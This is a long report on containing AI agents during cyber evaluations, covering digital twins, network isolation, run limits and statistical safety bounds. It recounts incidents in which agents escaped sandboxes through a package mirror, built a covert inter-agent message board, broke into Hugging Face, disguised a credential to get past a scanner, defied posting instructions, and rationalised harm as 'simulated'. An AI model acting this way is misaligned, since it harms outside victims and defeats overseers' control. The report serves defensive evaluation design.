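Each run should get a new twin built from the same written recipe. Otherwise a later agent may find access that an earlier one left open, and its score will partly reflect the earlier agent's work. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent found accounts in the real company's database that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. Rebuilding the twin would not have removed those accounts. This is another reason to treat any crossing as a problem for the whole batch of runs.

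The twin also has to keep working for as long as the agent runs. The runs in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the research model's target was set to exist for only 24 hours. When it disappeared, the agent scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for it. The Opus 4.6 agent had broken its target and then tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from ending the task. A harness can avoid both situations by checking regularly that the target still works and pausing the agent if it doesn't.

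To destroy a twin completely, evaluators need a list of everything they created for it, including disks, backups, accounts, keys and registered names. They delete each item, then test from outside that the addresses no longer respond and the keys no longer work. AWS recommends changing test credentials after each assessment and reviewing the logs for unintended activity, but it does not ask for proof that the environment is gone. That proof matters partly because a cloud provider can give a released address to another customer. If an old permission still lists the address, the next agent has written permission to attack that customer's system.

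Evaluators should keep the transcripts, network logs and recipe after the twin is deleted, and store them where the agent can't reach them. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. If a run has raised an alert, evaluators should freeze its twin for investigators before deleting anything.

### What to tell the agent about its environment

An agent that has been told everything is simulated has less reason to stop when something isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference the prompt could make to an agent that weighed evidence fairly:

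> odds that the system is real, after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the system is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is a copy)

In an example with invented numbers, an agent finds a security certificate that is 20 times more likely to appear on a real system than in a copy. If the prompt had led the agent to put the chance that the system is real at 1 in 1,000, the certificate raises that estimate to only about 2 per cent. If the agent's initial estimate was 1 in 10, the certificate raises it to about 69 per cent.

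Even a 2 per cent chance that the target is real would justify a pause, since pausing became worthwhile at 0.1 per cent in the earlier example with invented costs. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript and questioned it, the model in one reply put this chance at 5 per cent. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 to 2 per cent or less instead of treating the risk as a reason to pause. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm in 56 per cent and stopped or reduced its actions in 7 per cent.

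*Telling the agent the truth* about its connection has mixed support as a remedy. Anthropic suggested in July that it might have changed what the models did. In later replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the package, adding signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and it then looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 per cent of replays. Evaluators can't count on supplying such a line, because in all four incidents they did not know about the connection themselves.

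*Saying nothing* avoids a false statement but leaves the agent to guess. The Opus 4.6 agent's reasoning never described its environment as simulated, although its prompt also denied internet access. It still treated the targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages about the attacks. An agent ordered to attack something will probably assume that it may attack whatever it can reach, whether or not it is told that it is in a simulation.

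The Opus 4.7 replays suggest that permission can matter more than realism. Asked during the attack, the model said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real, and in 75 per cent that it had authority to be there. Anthropic then changed what the model saw:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the agent acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
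| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the agent to misread everything that follows.

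*Treating any doubt as a reason to stop* goes further. In replays of the research model's run, Anthropic added an option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model took it every time within four turns of losing its target, but only 40 per cent of the time within ten turns of deliberating about whether the internet was real. So the exit worked better when the agent faced a plain fact than when it had to judge its own uncertainty. An agent that strictly followed a rule based on doubt would also keep stopping inside a good twin, which is designed to look real.

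Evaluators can avoid most of this by having the agent check whether a system's address is on the list of targets. That is easy to do even when the agent can't tell from inside whether the system is real. The prompt can state truthfully that this is an exercise against the listed systems, forbid contact with any others, however relevant they seem, and offer the exit if the agent runs out of listed targets. The harness should repeat the list often. A reminder of scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent after three more turns of the model's own activity.

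These percentages come from replays of a few transcripts in which the agent was already misbehaving, so they may not apply to new runs. A false claim that the targets are simulated can also mislead the monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the targets as simulated, and about 50 per cent when it saw only the actions and their results. A monitor should therefore judge actions against the list of targets, whatever explanation the agent gives.

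### How faithful the copy should be

A poor copy can make a capability score too high or too low. The agent may succeed only because evaluators left out the real organisation's alarms and staff, or fail only because part of the copied software doesn't work. A poor copy is also easier to recognise as a test, and an agent that recognises a test may act differently.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, which makes some sandbox results hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model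 Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement could be caution that appears only when a model thinks it is being tested. Opus 5.5 had a similarly low rate, 3.3 per cent, but voiced less suspicion, which suggests that suspicion doesn't fully explain the improvement.

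Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of the incidents in a simulation where the model could only solve the task by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. In every harmful run, the model reasoned as if the situation were fake in some way. The models were right, so they might have held back on a system they believed was real. They might equally have convinced themselves that a real system was fake, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. Anthropic adds that an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

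Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether it is in a simulation may lean towards concluding that it is. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real.

Recognising a twin can make an agent commit more or fewer violations, so the violation rate measured there is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate elsewhere. A closer copy reduces this problem but costs more to build and maintain, and evaluators who copy more real files to achieve it are more likely to copy real secrets too. A closer copy also removes the signs by which an agent could notice that it has left the twin and entered a real system. If the copy is perfect, every observation is equally likely in both, so by Bayes' rule no observation changes the odds that the agent is in one rather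 than the other. Evaluators with a very faithful twin therefore can't claim in the safety case that the agent would recognise a real system and stop.

A workable compromise is to make the twin faithful wherever the capability score depends on it and leave the rest plainly artificial. A written list of targets need not reveal that the exercise is a test, because human penetration testers get one too. Before relying on the twin, evaluators could measure how convincing it is with Anthropic's method of showing results one at a time to separate instances of a model. If the model can't tell the twin's results from those of a real system that the evaluators own, the copy is probably close enough. Evaluators should publish how often the agent voiced suspicion during the runs, next to its score.

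## Removing network access

A disposable copy protects outsiders only while the agent cannot reach any other system. In the Anthropic and Google cases, a misconfigured environment gave agents a direct internet connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no direct connection but still reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, through a service OpenAI had given them for installing software. Evaluators who remove network access therefore have to consider both what the agent can contact directly and what each remaining service could do on its behalf.

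### Five levels of restriction

The table runs from the strictest level to the loosest. At each level the agent can also do what the stricter levels allow.

| Level | What the agent can still do | What can fail | Tasks that become impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Use the tools already installed and attack targets in the same sealed network. | Someone has left a link in place, or the agent breaks out into a host machine that has one. | Any task that needs a download, current information or an outside service. |
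| Internal mirror | Install software from a copy that the evaluators keep. | The mirror fetches from the internet on request, or agents can write to it. | Tasks that need web pages, or software missing from the mirror. |
| Monitored gateway | Read web pages that the gateway fetches and records. | A request carries data out, or the gateway passes on a request that changes something. | Tasks that need an upload, a login or a lasting connection. |
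| Allowlist | Connect to the listed destinations and use whatever they offer. | A listed site relays requests elsewhere, or changes after its approval. | Tasks that need a destination nobody foresaw. |
| Open access | Use the internet as a real attacker would. | Outsiders depend on the agent's restraint and the evaluators' monitoring. | None for lack of a connection. |

Evaluators can combine the middle levels. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a strict allowlist where possible, with a monitored gateway for any network access the agent needs.

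A package mirror can be frozen or live. Evaluators load a frozen mirror before the run and then disconnect it, so it can supply only the packages it already holds. A live mirror fetches a missing package from the internet when an agent asks for it. Evaluators then don't have to predict every package the agent will need, but the agent can make an internet-connected machine send requests.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a setup that mixed these levels. Each run had its own container, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI controlled the container's network boundary separately. Agents installed software through internal mirrors, including one that ran on Artifactory, JFrog's package service. Some workloads could also read internet content through a central web cache. OpenAI says this setup balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the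 threat at the time.

Restricting network access can also break tasks written for a connected machine, so evaluators should repeat the solvability check every time they change the level of access.

### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

An allowlist controls only the agent's first step. To see the rest, evaluators can draw a map in which *u* → *v* means that a program on system *u* can make system *v* do something on its behalf. The agent's reach is every system at the end of some chain of arrows that starts from its own machine. Consider this chain:

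> agent's machine → package service → internet

A firewall that blocks the agent's machine from the internet does not break this chain. OpenAI now prohibits both direct and "transitive" internet access for high-risk workloads, so no such chain is allowed.

Evaluators can't map every connection an agent could use, because some depend on undiscovered software flaws. A more cautious approach is to assume that the agent already controls every service it can contact, and then ask what it could reach from those services. If it could reach the internet, a single unknown flaw may be enough to let it contact outsiders. This approach rules out a live mirror, which is connected to the internet, but allows a frozen one with no outside connection.

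Services also connect agents to one another. If *n* agents can read from and write to the same service, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of agents can exchange messages. That is 1,225 pairs for 50 agents and 719,400 for 1,200. Blocking traffic between the agents' machines doesn't stop any of these pairs from exchanging messages through the service.

A gateway is itself a service that may need restricting. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, discusses proxies that add a password to an agent's requests so that the agent never sees it. He argues that such a proxy concentrates the agent's authority instead of removing it, so he recommends giving each agent a separate identity and limiting the proxy itself to a list of permitted destinations.

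Evaluators should enforce network limits on equipment that the agent can't control. A cyber evaluation may well require an agent to gain administrator rights on a machine, and an agent with those rights can switch off a firewall that runs there. The July incident gives some evidence for outside enforcement. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls, which were outside that machine, blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a service it was permitted to use.

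The credentials for changing the network need the same protection. On 19 July, agents that had obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems created new public entry points, which may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

### Blocked tasks and improvised messages

The problem began during training on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time, and at one point it tried to get out through Artifactory. That attempt failed but left a file on the service.

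On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this one and write their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. The shared credentials that OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages also let them write files, so they could build the board without exploiting any flaw.

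By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using the board and that there had been some forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in another workload used the central web cache to create files on Hugging Face, with credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. This showed that agents could use a channel meant for reading to make changes to outside systems. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

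On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI says the leaders of the incident response did not yet know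 about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents again reached the internet through it. That afternoon, they started a new message board in a part of the service they could still write to.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of ExploitGym. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and sent a total of over 70,000 messages and files. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the board's users were at most 6 per cent of the agents. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

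On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for the company's live service, and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

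Hugging Face was the main victim, but agents also used another person's account on an outside storage service to hold tools and stolen data. They broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base.

For METR's report, two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They analysed the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it provided free use of its models. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. METR's data lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. METR also did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR describes them as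 looking for clues about the scorer.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of identities in its research environment. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the break-in.

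OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the intrusion while it was happening. The alert that led to its discovery came six days after the intrusion ended and was about something else.

### What failed

The most basic failure was that agents could use Artifactory, which OpenAI provided as a source of packages, to send messages. According to METR, agents could post on the main board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and could see each other's downloads even before they began to communicate. The repairs in early July left both functions in place, and agents were using the service for messages again within days. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment after 20 July. Giving each run its own frozen, read-only mirror would have closed this channel, but would have required extra storage and preparation.

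Shared credentials made the first message board easy to build. This failure contributed to the incident but was not essential to it, because the second board appeared after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads.

The third failure was that information remained after the runs that produced it had ended. OpenAI gave each run a new container, but all the containers used the same long-lived service. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Responders eventually had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

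Rebuilding a server doesn't remove what a model has learned. During the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access, OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI later found that the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, had risen sharply in one of the training runs that contributed to this model. Evaluators who restart the same model in a clean environment may therefore see the same behaviour again. They should treat any misuse of a service during training as evidence of how the model may behave in later evaluations.

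OpenAI also had several warnings that did not lead to a lasting stop. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, responders saw the message board in June, and the outage in July revealed that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. A rule that any communication between isolated agents ends the run would have applied on 27 June, when on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

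It is impossible to tell whether stopping on 27 June would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI might have made the same incomplete repairs and resumed. There is stronger evidence that the shared service contributed. Agents used it to reach the internet, exchange messages and pass on what they found, so a single design decision weakened several protections.

### The incident of 20 September

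OpenAI published its plan for stricter network controls on 26 August. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that, less than four weeks later, an agent in a training run got past a domain-name filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other work with its most capable models.

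If this is the September case that Business Today reported, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Faster detection probably limited what the agent could do, but an agent can send data out or contact a stranger in much less than 15 minutes. Filtering domain names also leaves a connection in place and relies on the filter to control its use, whereas an environment with no outside route doesn't need a filter.

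### Verifying isolation before and during a run

Before the run, evaluators can test isolation by setting up their own machine outside the boundary and trying to contact it from every machine inside, including the targets, the mirrors, the gateway and the agent's machine. They should try every kind of connection the network supports, by address and by name, and then check the outside machine's log. They should also check that one permitted connection succeeds, because a broken testing tool could make an open network look closed.

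Evaluators also have to test isolation between runs. One way is to leave a harmless marker from the first sandbox in every service it can write to, then start a second sandbox and search for the marker there. They then rebuild the environment and search again. If the marker remains after the rebuild, the environment isn't single-use, even if every container is new.

These checks find open routes, but they can't rule out a flaw that a capable agent might discover. At midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed, but agents succeeded about 35 hours later. The service would have wrongly passed a test based on the failed attempts.

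Test attacks by people and AI agents can find some of these flaws before the run. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both, but would use AI agents only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A second sandbox around the first, which Anthropic suggests, serves the same purpose. Even if a long attack fails, other attackers or more time might still reveal a flaw.

The checks have to continue during the run because networks change. OpenAI warns that changes that seem unrelated, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap. It is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

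Probes can miss a route that opens only briefly. If a wrong firewall rule opens a route for *t* minutes and probes run every *T* minutes, the chance that at least one probe runs while the route is open is *t*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. For a 20-minute opening, the chance is one in three with hourly probes and 1 with probes every ten minutes.

Evaluators should also compare network logs from different layers. A connection that appears in the firewall's log but not in the gateway's log has bypassed the gateway. If a probe gets through or a monitor stops reporting, evaluators should end the run, because they no longer have evidence for the safety case's claim about the environment.

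According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies want operators to confirm that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents after an incident. OpenAI's repairs before 7 July focused on the flaws that agents had already used. A broader check might have shown that agents could still write messages to the rebuilt service.

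### American and Australian advice

Besides the allowlist and the gateway, the US practices recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. They also advise operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels and to map any route by which an agent could leave something behind for later or communicate without authorisation.

A strict allowlist alone would not have prevented the July incident, because the package service would have been on the list. Of the other recommendations, single-use infrastructure would have helped if it had covered the package service as well as the containers. Limits on communication between agents would also have helped if OpenAI had identified the service as a possible channel.

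ASD published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, two days after the Australian government announced plans for mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the government also released 18 recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent entered a government health website. ASD's guidance is mainly for senior leaders who authorise cyber capability tests. It covers test environments but not the systems where an organisation uses agents for ordinary work.

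ASD's key actions begin with threat modelling: evaluators work out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. Evaluators should then limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. They should also test their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems. Finally, they should fix vulnerabilities and apply what they learn from incidents and evaluations to later tests.

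The US practices are easier to check, because a reviewer can inspect the allowlist and confirm that every connection passes through the gateway. ASD's threat modelling is more likely to reveal that a permitted service is dangerous, but its quality depends on the people who do it. The advice on credentials addresses a weakness in the July incident, when the package service gave agents access tokens that were valid for a year. Short-lived credentials would not have been enough, because agents also learned to create new ones.

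Both sets of advice support layered protection. In its July advice on agentic AI, ASD also recommended strictly controlling interactions between systems and securing communication between agents. For a capability evaluation, it makes sense to use ASD's threat model to decide what belongs on the American allowlist.

Monitoring the network can miss an agent that uses a permitted connection with somebody else's credentials. The TechRadar column criticises the US practices for leaving identities and access tokens out of their monitoring recommendations, which cover the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The July incident supports this criticism, because the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop its agents was about unusual use of identities.

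### What a test without egress cannot show

A sealed test leaves out abilities that depend on the outside world. The July agents found exposed credentials in public data, turned ordinary web services into relays and stored material in a stranger's account. Agents on a sealed network could not have done any of this unless the evaluators had reproduced those services and data inside it. AISI had given its agents internet access for this reason, and it tightened its controls on that access before resuming its highest-risk tests.

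A high score on a test without internet access is easier to interpret than a low one. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardest simulated network, with the internet off, is strong evidence of capability despite the setup error. A low score might mean that the agent lacks the skill, or that it lacked a tool or information that any attacker could download. Evaluators shouldn't use a low score to argue that a model with internet access would be safe.

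A sealed test also gives limited evidence about restraint, because an agent that can't contact outsiders can't show whether it would leave them alone. Repeated attempts to get out are a clear warning, and evaluators should record them even though they fail. An agent that never tries may respect the boundary, or it may have noticed that there was no way out.

Evaluators can make up for some of what is lost by building a small imitation of the internet inside the boundary. It could include saved web pages, synthetic leaked credentials, and copies of common services. AISI's supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra used simulated internet targets. But the imitation contains only the routes its designers thought of, whereas the July agents combined public services in ways OpenAI had not expected. Evaluators can use it to test what an agent does with a planted password, but not to establish how many real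 passwords the agent would find.

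## Shortening the run and reducing the agent's other means

An agent on a sealed network can still work for days, run in hundreds of copies and use notes from earlier runs. Evaluators can make a test safer by restricting these means as well. But each restriction also limits what the test measures, and a clean record from short runs is weaker evidence about long runs than it appears.

### The axes besides the network

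| Axis | What reducing it prevents | What reducing it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | A long search for a way out, and harm that builds up before anyone reacts | Failures that appear late, such as forgotten instructions |
| Computing budget | Attempts at many different routes in a short time | Tasks that the agent solves only after long reasoning or many failures |
| Number of agents | Coordination, and one discovery leading to many breaches | What agents can do by dividing up the work |
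| Tools | Whole kinds of action, such as sending email | Skills that depend on the missing tool |
| Credentials | Entry to the systems that the credentials open | What the agent would do with legitimate access |
| Memory between runs | Agents reusing access or information from earlier runs | Improvement from one attempt to the next |

Under the principle Raftari calls "least capability", evaluators grant tools, credentials, computing, parallel agents and time separately for each task, and no agent receives a tool just because another task needs it. Raftari would also require special approval for large computing budgets and parallel agents, because both let an agent search more widely.

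Evaluators usually count the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A fast model can use as many tokens in an hour as a slow model uses in a day, so evaluators need to cap both time and tokens. These caps are different from a time horizon, which measures how long tasks take people.

The harness has to enforce these caps on everything the agent starts. Lu points out that programs, scheduled tasks and delegated work can continue after the agent has stopped. A small experiment in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) suggests that the enforced cap matters more than the one stated in the prompt. On two tasks, agents passed 1 of 8 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens, and 4 of 4 when the harness allowed 230,000 but the prompt still stated 115,000.

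A larger budget can add risk without adding much information. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, compared low and high reasoning budgets on 161 tasks. With the high budget, GPT-5.4 made 18.1 tool calls per run instead of 12.5, but its score rose by only 2.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool calls doubled and its score rose by 23.6 points. Each tool call is an opportunity to do something forbidden, so the gain in score relative to the added risk was much larger for Gemini than for GPT-5.4.

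Restricting an agent's tools can hide far more of its capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaw. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

The effect of memory was smaller in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cyber security benchmark. Giving agents feedback from their failed runs raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points. Without it, agents that had failed a task nearly always failed it again.

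### What a clean record supports

Suppose evaluators complete 300 one-hour runs without a forbidden outcome. If each run has the same probability *p* of a forbidden outcome and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

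> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 300 runs, the bound is 1 per cent per run.

The safety case's top claim covers a whole batch of runs, though. After *n* clean runs, the corresponding upper bound on the probability of at least one forbidden outcome in *m* further runs is 1 − 0.05<sup>*m*/*n*</sup>. After 300 clean runs, the bound for 100 further runs is 63 per cent. Evaluators would need about 29,800 clean runs to bring it down to 1 per cent, so they also need evidence that the containment works.

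Even the modest figure of 1 per cent per run depends on three assumptions.

The 1 per cent bound assumes that the monitoring catches every forbidden outcome. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 2 per cent, and if it catches one in ten, the bound is 10 per cent.

The bound from the 300 runs applies to a later test only if that test has the same mix of tasks. Agents seem more likely to break limits on impossible tasks. If only 30 of the runs involved such tasks, the bound for those tasks is about 10 per cent, which is the figure that applies to a later test made up entirely of them.

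Suppose the runs came in ten groups of 30, and each group shared a network configuration that determined all 30 results. Evaluators would then have only ten independent observations, and the bound would be 26 per cent. Repeating one task 300 times has a similar weakness, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes.

### From one hour to sixteen

To extend the result to longer runs, evaluators must assume how the risk changes over time. Let *H*(*t*) be the risk accumulated by hour *t*, defined so that the probability of no forbidden outcome by then is *e*<sup>−*H*(*t*)</sup>. The 300 one-hour runs without a forbidden outcome support an upper bound of about 0.01 on *H*(1).

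If the risk per hour is constant, a 16-hour run accumulates 16 times as much:

> *H*(16) = 16 × 0.01 = 0.16, and 1 − *e*<sup>−0.16</sup> ≈ 15%

If the hourly risk rises in proportion to elapsed time, the accumulated risk grows with the square of the run length, because it is the area under a rising straight line:

> *H*(16) = 16² × 0.01 = 2.56, and 1 − *e*<sup>−2.56</sup> ≈ 92%

The same 300 runs therefore support very different conclusions:

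| How the hourly risk changes | 95% upper bound for one 16-hour run | Clean one-hour runs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| It falls, so that accumulated risk grows with the square root of time | 4% | 1,190 |
| It stays constant | 15% | 4,770 |
| It rises in proportion to elapsed time | 92% | 76,300 |
| It is zero for the first hour and positive afterwards | No useful bound | No number is enough |

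Requiring 16 × 3/*n* to be at most 0.01 gives an *n* of 4,800. The exact calculation gives about 4,770.

Evaluators could instead complete 299 clean runs of 16 hours each, which support a bound of 1 per cent without assuming anything about how the risk changes during the run. These runs take 4,784 hours in total, about as long as 4,770 one-hour runs. Short runs therefore don't reduce the total running time needed to support a claim about long ones, but they have the advantage that less can go wrong in each.

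### OpenAI's long-running model

One case casts doubt on the assumption of constant risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI staff began to use it in a limited, monitored trial, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

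In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in it and then posted its work. Earlier models had given up on the public submission.

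OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A disclosure by one developer's agent therefore affected the result of another organisation's evaluation.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential and openly explained that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is not enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve.

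OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so it trained this one to retain them. A new monitor reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model entered other machines belonging to its user without a good reason and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. In a capability evaluation with a written scope, that would be at least a near-miss.

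After these tests, OpenAI restored limited internal access. As of 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks. It did not give the number or length of the runs, so outsiders cannot calculate a 3/*n* bound from this record.

### Does the hourly risk stay constant?

In the contest case, a test much shorter than an hour would have ended before the agent got out. This suggests that the risk is low at first and rises as the agent keeps trying. OpenAI's account is a good reason not to assume constant risk, but it can't show how fast the risk grows, because OpenAI published no failure rates by hour and its internal use differed from its evaluations in tasks as well as in length.

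*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better unit than the hour, the safety-critical opportunity, which is a point at which the agent could break a rule. If the risk at each opportunity never falls below *ε*, the probability of a violation within *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, even if the opportunities aren't independent. An agent that is making progress may meet few such opportunities in an hour, while a stuck agent may meet dozens, so the hourly risk can rise even if the risk at each opportunity stays the same.

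A long run does not always make a violation inevitable, however. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves at each opportunity, the total risk cannot exceed 2 per cent. Risk may fall over time because the agent gives up, or because any network connection left open by mistake would have caused trouble in the first few minutes.

Some failures occur only after a run passes a threshold. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness in a long run may replace earlier text with a summary (compaction). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, warns that compaction can drop safety constraints that have not yet mattered to the task. A run that ends before the first compaction can't reveal this failure. Anthropic's internal research model reached a different kind of threshold when its target disappeared after 24 hours.

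*The Horizon Gap* also discusses a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that suddenly went wrong and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how much text was in the model's context. They were failures of competence, not breaches of a boundary, but they show that good average performance can hide abrupt breakdowns.

Evaluators can look for late failures without leaving every test running for 16 hours. They can set the harness to compact its text early in a short run, then check whether the agent still follows its rules. They can also resume recorded runs from a late point, as Anthropic did in its replays. Resuming a run is imperfect because the evaluators have to rebuild the environment and the agent may choose differently the second time.

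Blocked attempts provide further evidence because they are more common than forbidden outcomes. Raftari suggests survival analysis, which uses both the times of violations and the lengths of runs that ended without one. Suppose evaluators complete 300 four-hour runs and record 2 first attempts in hour one, 3 in hour two, 5 in hour three and 9 in hour four. These figures would be strong evidence against the constant-risk row of the table.

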